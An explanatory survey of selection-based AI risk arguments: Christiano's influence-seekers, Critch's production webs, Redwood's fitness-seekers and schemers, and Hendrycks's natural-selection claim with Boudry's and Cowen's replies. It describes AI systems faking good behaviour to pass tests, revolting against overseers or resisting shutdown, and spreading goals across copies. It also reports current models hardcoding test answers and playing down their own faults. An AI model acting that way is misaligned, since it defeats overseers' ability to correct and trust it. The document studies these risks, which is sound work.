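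If AI comes first, the wage argument still applies to any software worker that is cheap to copy. Shulman had already extended his argument this way in a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. But an AI system's owner can copy it without asking whether it would find life worth living, and the system might not start with human motives, so a forecast of its values would need some account of what training produces.

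## Failure stories about influence-seeking AI

Unlike ems, which would start with human motives, an AI system trained from scratch would get its motives from training. Paul Christiano described what those motives might be in *What failure looks like* (2019), a post about what could go wrong if nobody solves "intent alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. He thought catastrophe would probably not take its stereotyped form, in which one powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone else. In his own stories, many organisations have come to rely on AI before anything goes badly wrong. He thought the same problems would arise inside a single AI lab if progress were much faster.

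Christiano does not treat these failures as near certain. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

### Getting what we can measure

Part I of the post is about goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning is very effective at the first kind of task because it can search huge numbers of strategies and keep those that score well.

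Reported crime, for example, falls when there is less crime, but also when victims stop complaining. A law enforcement system that searches hard enough for ways to lower the figure may find ways to discourage complaints. Christiano expects people to notice such failures for a while and choose better measures. As the economy grows more complex, however, they would have to hand that job to AI systems too, and those systems would pursue measurable targets of their own. A country that slowed this shift would fall behind economically and militarily. People might go on getting richer for years, with no clear moment at which they lost control, an outcome Christiano calls "going out with a whimper".

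*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) reports a doubt raised by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. Since the industrial revolution, societies have relied on more and more proxies and pursued them harder, yet life has kept getting better. That is good evidence that imperfect proxies need not be ruinous. But throughout that period, people could still judge for themselves when a proxy had stopped working, and in Christiano's story they lose that ability.

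### How influence-seekers get in and stay in

Part II is about entities that act to expand their own influence. Christiano's examples include organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. He argues that training could produce AI systems of this kind without anyone intending it.

Developers use training to search through an enormous number of policies, refine those that perform well on some objective, and eventually deploy some of them. Suppose one customer-service policy aims to help customers. Another aims to gain influence, and understands its situation well enough to work out that developers will give more responsibility to a system with a record of helping customers. Both give the same answers and get the same score. Christiano argues that any influence-seeking policy that understands the world this well would perform well in training, because doing so is a good way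 to gain influence.

Influence-seeking policies may be very difficult to remove once they exist. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeker. Careless testing can make the problem worse. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate policies are influence-seeking, and they study the tests so closely that they always pass. The other 990 are well-meaning but make mistakes, and each test eliminates a tenth of those remaining. After 20 tests, influence-seekers make up about 8% of the survivors, and after 44 they make up about half.

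Christiano compares attempts to suppress influence-seeking to immune systems, and argues that they work only while the people or programs doing the suppressing know something the influence-seeker doesn't. If AI systems come to outthink people, suppression will also have to be automated, and the systems that do it may themselves seek influence.

At first, influence-seekers would gain influence mostly by being useful. They would earn money for their owners, give reasonable policy advice and make people happy. Occasionally one would fail visibly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources to keep anyone from shutting it down. People would broadly understand the danger but might not know how large it was, and reducing it could be expensive. If they handled small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized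 one that frightened them into a bigger response.

The danger becomes acute once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. Christiano expects this failure to come during a war, a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack or some other shock. Suppose a system's present influence is worth 1 unit to it, a successful revolt would raise that to 5, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. It does better by revolting only if the chance of success is above 20%. In normal times the chance might be 2%, so the system behaves perfectly. If a war raises the chance to 30%, the system revolts against its overseers, even though its aims haven't changed. Other systems facing similar odds would revolt at about the same time, and each revolt would make the next more likely to succeed.

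Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", although he also describes quieter versions. In one, as armies and bureaucracies automate, leaders might one day find that their orders are not carried out. Any attempt to restore control would depend on the same automated systems.

### A count and a selection claim

Part II combines two premises, either of which could be true without the other. First, Christiano says that a wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the goal developers intend is a narrower target, so influence-seeking may be more common among the policies that training could find. This resembles the power-seeking theorems, in which most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. The second premise is a selection argument that influence-seeking patterns tend to increase their own influence, so they can come to dominate a large system unless competition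 or deliberate suppression prevents it.

The two premises matter at different stages. If an influence-seeker and a well-meaning policy get identical scores, training favours neither, and the covariance between influence-seeking and success in the Price equation is zero. Equal scores explain why training might fail to remove influence-seekers, but not why it would produce many of them. To explain that, Christiano relies on the premise about how many possible policies seek influence. This premise matters much less after deployment. If influence-seekers gain responsibility faster than other systems, they can take over even if they start out very rare, like the expanders that began at 1% of the population in the earlier example.

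Thorstad's objections to counting goals therefore apply to the first premise, since a training process may be far more likely to reach some policies than others. Christiano gave a similar reason for reassurance. Training gradually modifies policies that already work, rather than picking at random from all possible policies, so it might produce policies that do roughly the right thing early on, when influence-seeking would still be too unsophisticated to earn a good score.

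He also gave a reason this might not last. Training would eventually produce systems sophisticated enough that influence-seeking would improve their training scores. If such a system still had an imperfect idea of its intended goal, a small increase in influence-seeking would improve its score as much as a small improvement in its idea of the goal. Which of these changes training made would then depend on details nobody knows. Christiano said he did not know how often influence-seeking policies would appear. He found it very plausible that they would appear by default, and less likely but still possible that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

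Other objections concern the persistence premise. Carlier and Davidson note that operators will switch some AI systems off after each run, which limits how much those systems can carry forward. This amounts to a failure of retention, one of Lewontin's three conditions. A system that keeps no money, memory or copies from one job to the next can't build up influence, even if it is influence-seeking. Suppression could also work. Christiano's argument that it would eventually fail depends on AI systems outthinking whatever monitors them, and he doesn't estimate when that would happen.

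### Hanson's reply from economics

Hanson criticized the story on different grounds in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He read it as a claim about agents in the economist's sense, people paid to act for someone else (the "principal"). When the principal can't see everything an agent knows and does, the agent may be able to earn more than the job requires. Economists call the extra "agency rent". For example, a financial adviser collects agency rent by steering clients towards funds that pay high commissions.

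Hanson accepts that AI agents might collect rents. He expects these to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so both people and AI systems would gain more as the systems become more capable. For people to end up much worse off, the losses would have to grow far faster than the gains, and he knew of nothing in the large literature on agency that supports this. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more, results are noisier or agents coordinate more easily, but not that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the resulting losses are typically modest.

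He illustrates the point with a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help running a kingdom. He says it is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing more capable advisers. He puts the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI will be radically different.

Stuart Armstrong, who with Sandberg had criticised Hanson's colonisation model, responded with historical examples of child rulers in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* (2019). Richard III, the "protector" of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, at ten, and his chief administrator removed him after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study settings where institutions punish agents who go too far, so their results provide little evidence about agents whom nobody can punish.

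These cases show that delegation can fail completely, a possibility the standard models leave out. They are weaker evidence that cleverer agents are more dangerous. Armstrong himself noted that advisers have also deposed many adult rulers. One reader replied that what matters is whether child rulers lose their thrones more often than adults do, but nobody in the exchange gave the two rates.

Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his story needs unusually high rents, and he said it does not. Ordinary rents are enough if AI systems accumulate them and later use them for their own ends. If an agent buys a gun with its earnings and shoots the principal, economists would not count the principal's loss as agency rent.

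Even a small rent can give AI systems a large share of new capital if they save more of their income than people do. Suppose AI systems keep 4% of all income and invest all of it, while people receive the other 96% and save a tenth of it. The AI systems then acquire 4 units of new capital for every 9.6 that people acquire, or about 29% of the total. People might grow richer throughout, but like Bostrom's eudaemonic agents, they would lose their share of influence over the future. This loss would be only relative unless the AI systems used their influence against people.

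The size of the rents still matters, because an AI system that collects none has little to accumulate. Carlier and Davidson think that rents could be large if tasks become more complex and harder to monitor. But AI systems are easy to copy, and competition among copies could push rents down, much as copying pushes down wages in Hanson's em economy. Existing models can't settle how large the rents would be. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Hanson objected that critics can always dismiss economic theory by pointing to its assumptions. He added that he had claimed only that the burden of argument lay with the other side.

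He seems right that greater intelligence in an agent is not enough to ruin the principal. But his reply mostly doesn't address the persistence premise, because he assumes that someone can enforce the terms on which agents work. Carlier and Davidson suggest that if people could not enforce contracts with AI systems, they would quickly notice and stop using the systems. In Christiano's story, people gradually lose that option as society comes to depend on automated systems.

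Hanson also thought it was too early to do much, and compared the effort to worrying about cars or nuclear weapons in the year 1000. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), he argued that people would know more about the problem later and had better uses for their resources in the meantime. This argument was stronger when there were few capable AI agents to study.

### Competition among firms

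Christiano said that his concern did not depend on the details of machine learning, and that the same patterns could arise in an economy of many interacting agents. Andrew Critch developed the argument about many agents in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He uses "robust agent-agnostic process" to mean a process that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to keep one member away.

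His main story is about a "production web". Companies adopt software that manages staff and recommends business decisions, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction, robotics and other industries begin to trade mainly with one another, until together they can operate without any human input. They sell goods to people very cheaply, so it is hard to argue in court that they harm consumers. Governments can't follow what the companies are doing, and by the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend too heavily on the companies to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

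Critch then varies the roles in the story. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract more business, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. The outcome is the same each time because competition keeps rewarding faster production, and people are the slowest part of production.

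The fastest version begins with software organisations that negotiate deals for a digital currency, and ends with factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five more a day until it runs out of resources. If none ran out, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. Three of the organisations agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors, and each then expands as fast as it can to defend itself against the others. The race resembles Hanson's, except that everyone else lives on the disputed territory.

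These stories require a persistent advantage for companies that hand over more control. The companies need not have any aim beyond production, and it doesn't matter how many possible goals would lead a system to seek influence, as it does in Christiano's argument. Critch concludes that making individual AI systems safe will not be enough unless people also reduce the competitive pressure or find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He does not think that every process of this kind is harmful. He supports a proposal for companies to compete at providing AI regulation, and he cites research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards.

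Critch's stories also assume that the companies' systems don't pursue what their shareholders want. He describes the companies' real objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productivity early in the boom. If a company's systems did pursue what its shareholders want, it could automate just as fully and would have no obvious reason to destroy the oxygen they breathe. Competition might still force it to, if restraint put it at a disadvantage and its rivals showed none. Christiano's idea of "strategy-stealing", that well-aligned systems could use whatever methods work for their rivals, suggests that the company might not have to fall behind. Critch's case is therefore strongest where the damage falls on everyone and the benefit goes to whoever causes it.

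In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and co-authors also have competition among firms and institutions do the selecting.

### Selection inside training

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has instead applied the argument to the training process. Its "behavioral selection model" starts from the question of which motivations would make an AI system behave in ways that cause training to keep those motivations. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) summarises and builds on this model.

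The model is a diagram of causes and effects. An action in training leads to a reward, the reward leads training to reinforce the motivation that produced the action, and reinforcement gives that motivation influence over how the system behaves in deployment. That influence can then have further effects, such as long-term power. A motivation is fit, in Redwood's sense, to the extent that the actions it prompts bring it influence in deployment.

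Redwood identifies three families of motivation that could be as fit as possible. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something just before it in the causal chain, such as reward. Schemers want something that comes after it, such as long-term power, and behave well in training to get it. "Kludges" are collections of motives from further back in the chain that happen to add up to the right behaviour. All three behave almost identically in training, so selection on behaviour can't distinguish between them.

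Whether training produces a fitness-seeker or a schemer depends on what Redwood calls "implicit priors", meaning whatever else makes training more likely to produce one motivation than another. Both motivations are simple, since a single goal covers every situation. But a schemer also needs to reason that it should behave well now for the sake of something later, and that it should stop if this is no longer the best plan. A schemer never uses the second part of that reasoning during training, so that part might disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. This argument is more specific than Christiano's count because it considers how training works as well as how many goals there are. It still partly shares the count's difficulty, since the result depends on how likely training is to produce each motivation, and Redwood has no measurements of that.

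Fitness-seekers differ in what exactly they want. The best-known kind, the reward-seeker, wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another kind cares only about the return on its current action, which is the reward that follows it, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r* is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor from the power-seeking theorems. Developers of language models usually give one reward at the end of an episode, and Redwood treats the two kinds as behaving identically in that case. They could behave differently when a system has a chance to seize control, because a system that cares about one action at a time has less reason to cooperate with its own later actions.

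Redwood uses "influence-seeker" more narrowly than Christiano does. The term means a fitness-seeker that wants, as an end in itself, to be the system doing the work, usually only within the current round of selection or deployment. Redwood would class many of Christiano's influence-seekers as schemers, because they wait years for a chance to revolt.

Reward-seekers are easier to catch than influence-seekers. Developers could run an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a system control over its own reward in an isolated setting. A reward-seeker that believed the offer should set its reward to the maximum, even knowing that the developers would then decline to deploy it. An influence-seeker would turn the offer down to protect its chances of deployment.

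Removing the systems that fail such tests could therefore leave developers with the ones that hide. Suppose 100 training runs produce 60 reward-seekers, 10 influence-seekers and 30 aligned systems. If the test catches every reward-seeker and nothing else, a quarter of the systems that pass are misaligned, down from 70% before the test. But if the runs produce 85 reward-seekers, 10 influence-seekers and only 5 aligned systems, two-thirds of those that pass are influence-seekers. Training a system against the test could be even worse, because it might teach a reward-seeker to distrust the offer.

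Redwood thinks developers could avoid this fairly easily if they were not in a race, because they could stop when they found a problem and work out its cause. In a race, they must either deploy a visibly misaligned system, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind. Competition among companies therefore makes training more likely to select for concealment.

### Evidence from current models

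Redwood Research's later post *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well. They write the expected test answers into their code instead of solving the problem, train models on test data, and play down faults in their own work. Redwood also cites problems that Ryan Greenblatt found when he gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 very difficult and wide-ranging tasks. It describes the misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

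This is good evidence that training rewards the appearance of success and that models respond to it, but much weaker evidence about their goals. By Redwood's definitions, a fixed habit of copying in expected answers is not fitness-seeking, because its aim lies too far back in the causal chain. A kludge of such habits could explain much of what people have observed. Redwood also acknowledges that models may simply be bad at hard-to-check tasks because they have had little useful feedback on them. The distinction matters in practice because a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to seize its reward, while a system with a bundle of bad habits is unlikely to invent one.

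Redwood considers fitness-seekers safer than schemers in several ways. Developers can often give them what they want while giving up almost nothing. Different copies don't share a goal, so a reward-seeker assigned to monitor another copy of itself would gain by reporting it. Fitness-seekers also tend to reveal themselves early, because many of them care only about the present task and would gain nothing by waiting.

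Fitness-seekers could still do great harm. Redwood thinks the most immediate danger is work that only looks good. AI safety research is hard to check, so developers who rely on fitness-seekers to do it might end up with impressive reports and false confidence. This is the same failure as in Part I of Christiano's story, but inside an AI company. People or other AI systems could also bribe fitness-seekers by promising them reward, and very capable fitness-seekers might decide that taking control was the most reliable way to secure even a modest aim.

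Redwood also worries that AIs' motives would change during deployment, where Christiano's persistence premise applies again. Suppose one copy out of thousands adopts a long-term goal, perhaps because someone has given it an unusually ambitious task. Unlike a copy that wants only a high reward for its current task, it has a reason to spread its goal through shared memory, files or messages, since more copies working towards the goal would help to achieve it. The goal might therefore spread after arising only once, even though training never favoured it. As evidence that traits can spread in this way, Redwood cites a period when xAI's model Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. That episode involved an odd persona, not a plan, and shows at most that one of the necessary steps is possible.

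Besides trying to catch models with bad motives, developers can try to make training select less strongly for those motives. In "inoculation prompting", they tell the model during training that it may exploit flaws in the scoring. A model that only wants to follow instructions can then exploit these flaws too, and score about as well as a fitness-seeker. Redwood considers the method promising but fears that it might encourage scheming, because it keeps the idea of protecting one's values from training prominent throughout training.

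Redwood also doubts that behavioural selection will keep shaping AI motives indefinitely. It expects that once AI labour is abundant enough, designing a new system's thinking directly will be more efficient than rewarding good behaviour and seeing what emerges. Selection inside training would then matter less, although companies and their systems would still compete over which designs to build.

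## The claim that natural selection favours AIs over humans

Christiano's influence-seekers and Critch's automated companies spread because competition rewards them. Hendrycks extends the idea to AI development as a whole. In his account, companies, armies and users keep deciding which AI designs to copy and which to drop, and those decisions add up to natural selection even if nobody means them to. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

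1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
2. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Because the first premise is qualified with "may", it supports only a conclusion qualified the same way. Concluding "probably" requires strong selection on AI, which Hendrycks expects because AI systems will vary a lot, change quickly and operate amid fierce commercial and military competition.

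He uses "selfish" to mean self-propagating at others' expense, with or without intent. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, because the mother can then bear his cubs sooner. So is an AI system that takes over a task and leaves people out of work, even if it has no concept of humans. The definition covers both a system that resists being switched off and an obedient one that does somebody's job more cheaply. Critics of the argument mostly have the first kind in mind.

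### Variation, retention and fitness in AI

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will vary because he does not expect a single system to suddenly surpass all others. He thinks many systems will improve gradually, with armies, companies and individuals adapting them to different needs. Variety is also useful, because several models that make different mistakes are usually more accurate together than one model, and a mixed population is less likely to fall to a single attack. He doubts that this gives AI systems a lasting reason to keep people involved as a source of different opinions, which he compares to adding toddlers to a jury of adults in the hope of better verdicts.

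Retention requires only that new systems resemble earlier ones. Developers can copy a model, modify it or train another to imitate it, and even a model trained from scratch usually reuses designs and data that worked before. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers, whose designs can carry over into new products without biological reproduction. After Internet Explorer lost its users, Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

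Hendrycks argues that AI systems will differ in fitness because people will copy useful systems more than useless ones. People will also copy systems that only seem useful, such as a model that tells its users what they want to hear. He adds that a system can last longer by being hard to remove. For example, a company is more likely to keep running a system it has built its daily operations around than one it can easily switch off.

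Boudry (2025), a philosopher who has published on biological and cultural evolution, agrees in *The Selfish Machine* that AI systems already meet the three conditions. GPT, Claude and Gemini differ from one another, each has a line of descent, and the market eliminates the failures. But he disagrees with Hendrycks about what follows from this.

In a set of lecture slides, Hendrycks claims that his argument has an advantage over other arguments about AI risk because the conditions guarantee some selection, leaving only the question of how much. This is true of selection itself, but the conditions do not determine which traits selection favours, so they do not guarantee selfishness. If selfish systems spread more slowly than others, stronger selection would eliminate them sooner.

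Hendrycks bases his view of which traits selection favours partly on the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models have gained abilities that their developers did not plan or foresee. At each step, developers accepted less transparency and control in return for better performance. This is decent evidence that competition erodes safety properties that limit performance. It is weaker evidence that competition makes AIs selfish, since a system can be hard to understand without being hard to control.

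The paper's title refers to a separate comparison, between AI systems and people. Hendrycks notes that computer chips run at least a million times faster than neurons, so a mind that could use this full advantage would have about 11 days of thinking time for each second of ours. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) restate the argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* and ask readers to imagine a new kind of human that does not die of old age, thinks and acts 30% faster each year, and can create adult offspring for a few thousand dollars. After ten years, such humans would be about 14 times as fast as at the start.

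Such people would almost certainly gain influence over everyone else, and they could do so while being pleasant. Humans might similarly lose most of their economic and political influence to AI systems that were never selected for aggression or deceit. So this part of the argument could hold even if the second premise is false.

### Weak and strong side-constraints

Hendrycks's clearest example of selection for bad behaviour concerns side-constraints, the rules a system must follow while it pursues its goal. In the example, one company tells its AI system never to break the law. A less scrupulous company tells its system not to get caught, or to break the law only when the likely fine is smaller than the profit. Hendrycks argues that the system with the weaker rule will generally do better because it has all of its rival's options and a few more.

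Suppose, with invented numbers, that each system closes 1,000 deals a year at a profit of $100 each. In 20 of those deals, breaking the law would bring in another $500 but carry a 5% chance of a $2,000 fine. The expected fine is $100, so the flexible system gains an average of $400 on each of the 20 deals. It earns about $108,000 a year, compared with $100,000 for the law-abiding system. If other companies copy whichever system earns more, the weaker constraint will spread, even though the flexible system obeys the law in 98% of its deals.

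In this example, the flexible system's advantage depends on the chance of getting caught. If that chance were 30%, the expected fine would be $600, and the flexible system would obey the law every time. The strong constraint costs nothing once the chance reaches 25%. Flexibility could even be a handicap if the system misjudges the odds, or if customers suspect that a system willing to cheat the authorities would also cheat them. Hendrycks is right that extra options can't hurt an agent that uses them well, provided others don't treat it differently for having them, but companies don't always treat a known cheat like an honest supplier.

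### Why cooperation might leave humans out

Natural selection has also produced a good deal of generosity. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that have failed to feed, and sterile ants spend their lives serving their colony. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain such behaviour and argues that they would lead AI systems to help one another but not humans.

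Direct reciprocity works when two individuals meet repeatedly and can repay favours. Indirect reciprocity works through reputation, because others are more willing to help someone known to be helpful. Both require the other side to have something to offer. Hendrycks thinks people will have little to offer once AI systems are far more capable, and compares this to how rarely humans cooperate with ravens.

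Economists would object that trade can benefit both sides even when one is worse at everything. A lawyer who types quickly may still hire a slower typist, because her own time is worth more in court. But an AI system that is short of time could run another copy of itself. As with Hanson's ems, copying could push wages so low that people could still sell their work but not live on what they earned.

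Kin selection favours help between relatives. The standard condition, Hamilton's rule, is

rb > c

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the extent to which they share inherited information beyond what chance would produce. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so helping spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost. If *r* were 0.001, the benefit would have to be more than a thousand times the cost. Hendrycks words the condition backwards, writing that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, but the correct version supports his conclusion. An AI system is closely related to its own copies and hardly at all to us. He notes that we are much more closely related to cows, and would not like AI systems to treat us as we treat them.

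Today, helpfulness spreads among AI systems without kinship, because people who get good help from a system pay for more copies of it. But this is a case of reciprocity, and it lasts only while people pay for the copying.

Group selection can favour individuals that make sacrifices for their group, if groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. Hendrycks expects this to exclude humans too, because a group of AI systems that includes people will lose to one without them unless the people contribute something. Selection between groups can also make their members more hostile to outsiders, as in chimpanzees, which cooperate within their troop and attack other troops viciously.

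Hendrycks also does not rely on intelligent systems discovering morality. This would protect people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for humans, and the systems act on them. An AI system convinced that it should maximise total pleasure might conclude that digital minds use space and energy more efficiently than people do.

Most of these arguments apply to a late stage, when AI systems no longer need people. Hendrycks and colleagues say that people would at first select cooperative systems, and would lose control of selection only once AI systems ran most processes and dealt mainly with one another. The forecast therefore depends on people giving up control of selection before then.

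### Objectives and internal safety

Hendrycks suggests several ways to resist selection inside individual AI systems. Developers could choose training objectives more carefully, since systems readily exploit loopholes in them. In one boat-racing game, an AI kept circling the same three targets for points and never finished the race. To avoid tying a system to one set of values, developers could have it simulate a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different ethical views bargain and vote. If people thought utilitarianism had a 40% chance of being right, its delegates would get 40% of the seats.

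Developers could also add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that checks a system's planned actions and blocks harmful ones, and use other tools to inspect the system's internals for deception. Hendrycks thinks all these measures have weaknesses. For example, a system trained to report its beliefs honestly might wrongly come to believe that its plans are good for people. He recommends using many imperfect safeguards together, along with institutions that reduce the competition.

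### The domestication objection

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), accept that AI systems evolve, but argue that Hendrycks should have compared them to domesticated animals such as dogs, not wild ones such as lions. The ancestors of dogs met all three of Lewontin's conditions, since they varied, passed on their traits and left different numbers of puppies. But people decided which dogs would breed, and dogs became tame. Boudry points out that breeders selected ruthlessly against aggression, so that a dog that attacks a person is likely to be put down or kept from breeding.

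Boudry and Friederich build on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who uses "Darwinian spaces" to show that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how faithfully copies resemble their originals. Computer viruses are a marginal case. The most infectious ones spread, but people often design them and they may never mutate. For AI, Boudry considers the most important dimension to be whether selection is blind or guided, and he thinks only blind selection tends to produce selfishness.

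In biology, an animal counts as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since many roam freely and choose their own mates. Boudry argues that, by this standard, AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. People decide which models to build and release, and they mostly want friendly ones. GPT-5 was not the offspring of a GPT-4 that had outcompeted other models in the wild. When a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife, its maker rushes to correct it. Some models have become so cautious that users complain they are boring.

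AI developers may even have an easier job than dog breeders. Thousands of years of breeding have not removed every wolf trait from dogs, and farm animals still struggle when someone tries to kill them. An AI system has no wild ancestor whose survival instinct developers would need to breed out. Boudry suggests that it should have no such instinct and never resist being switched off, like the cow in Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which cheerfully recommends cuts of itself to diners.

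Boudry also denies that ruthless companies must make ruthless products. Airlines compete hard, but passengers want safety, and flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. He argues that governments have similar reasons to avoid selfish AI, since a country at war may want a robot that kills its enemies but not one that kills its own operators.

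In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, digital as well as biological, whereas he says instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thought and motivation are connected. He agrees that it would be very dangerous to let superintelligent systems fight for survival with the winners reproducing, but he sees no sign that anyone is about to do so. Friederich, who was the more worried of the two, became less concerned about evolution but still fears other routes to disaster.

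The objection is powerful because it holds even if we accept Hendrycks's whole evolutionary framework. It shows that his second premise, as stated, is too broad. Selection produces selfishness in some conditions and docility in others, so a forecast for AI has to specify which conditions will hold.

### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a related complaint in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, April 2023). Biology and economics have many formal models of competition, and he asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had not built one.

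Cowen wanted any such model to include two assumptions. The first is that people will, at least for a while, spread the AI systems that please them. Most people don't look for ruthless employees or research assistants, so it isn't obvious why they would choose ruthless software. The second is that people can offer AI systems contracts that reward good work. In standard economic theory, a well-designed contract can get the best possible result from a risk-neutral system. A risk-averse system will do less than it should but may still do a fair amount. If a system does nothing useful, people will stop investing in it, which selects against laziness.

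Cowen was unimpressed by the paper's anecdotes. In one, a dog in Paris got a steak for rescuing a drowning child and then began pushing children into the Seine. In another, people in colonial Delhi bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, a story Cowen thinks is probably false. Neither is much evidence of which assistants people will choose in a decentralised market.

The contract assumption is the weaker of the two, since it requires someone to judge the work and enforce the terms, and people gradually lose the ability to do this in Christiano's stories. But Hendrycks can't easily rebut Cowen's first assumption with verbal argument alone. Pleasing users may conflict with serving them, and serving them may harm other people, but how often and how badly are quantitative questions.

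### What Hendrycks can reply

Hendrycks had discussed artificial selection in an appendix, before either reply appeared. He argues there that the people nominally in charge are often not free to choose. A company that selects a risky AI system to keep up with its rivals is doing what competition requires, and he thinks it makes little sense to call this anything but natural selection. (Philosophers of biology disagree about whether guided processes count as natural selection. Hendrycks cites Godfrey-Smith, whose framework Boudry and Friederich use against him, for the view that the distinction has no theoretical importance in biology.)

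Hendrycks and colleagues give OpenAI as an example. It began as a non-profit in 2015 and adopted a for-profit structure in 2019, when it needed money to compete. Employees who cared about safety left to found Anthropic, which later decided it too had to sell products. Boudry accepts the account of OpenAI but not the conclusion. The example shows that competition can change what a company does, but not that the company's customers began to want disloyal software.

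A better reply is that breeders select for their own benefit. Boudry himself says that people bred some dogs for aggression towards other animals. An AI system can be tame towards its owner and still deceive regulators, manipulate the public or put competitors out of business. Airline safety supports Boudry's argument because the customers are on the plane, but social media is a harder case for him, since the paying customers are mostly advertisers and the users bear much of the harm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how platforms kept and refined whichever algorithms held users' attention longest, which they call "survival of the most addictive".

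Hendrycks also uses aviation as an example, but credits government for the improvement in safety. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve aircraft designs, and commercial aviation deaths fell by 95% in 20 years. Nuclear power, Boudry's other example of a technology that became safer, is also strictly regulated, though he considers the regulation excessive. Both cases suggest that domestication works when somebody enforces it on every competitor, and they give less support to the idea that customers would achieve it alone.

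In war, the incentive to keep control can also be weaker than Boudry suggests. Hendrycks imagines leaders who are sure they will lose unless they give their AI systems more autonomy, which carries a 10% chance of losing control of them. If the leaders would win as long as they kept control, and they value victory at 1 and defeat at 0, autonomy is the better bet unless losing control is worse than −9. Leaders may therefore accept a substantial risk of a disloyal system even though they don't want one.

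His most direct answer is that a capable AI system, unlike a dog, might work out what the people selecting it are looking for and fake it. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people can behave well when others are watching. Volkswagen similarly programmed cars to pollute less during emissions tests than on the road.

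### The dispute in the Price equation

In terms of the Price equation, developers can counter a trait in two ways. They can reduce the number of successors that systems with the trait leave, which changes the selection term, or they can alter the successors, which changes the transmission term.

The earlier population, split evenly between expanding and steady agents, can illustrate both if the expanders stand for selfish systems. Developers would have to lower the selfish share by about 4.5 percentage points a round to cancel selection through the transmission term, for instance by retraining one in twelve of the selfish systems' successors to be unselfish. To hold the selfish share at 1%, they would have to retrain a larger fraction of those successors, about one in six, because almost all of a rare selfish system's competitors grow more slowly than it does. These numbers illustrate the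 arithmetic and are not estimates for real AI systems.

The kind of domestication Boudry describes works mainly through the selection term. If buyers and regulators reduce the selfish type's growth factor from 1.2 to 0.9, its share falls from 50% to 47.4% in one round without any retraining, because the covariance between selfishness and success is now negative.

Hendrycks's appendix gives a more careful version of Lewontin's conditions that allows for both methods. The trait itself must help cause greater spread, and successors must retain it "without developmental bias". Developers who steadily train selfishness out of each new generation introduce such a bias. So by his own account, it is not enough to show that AI systems vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates.

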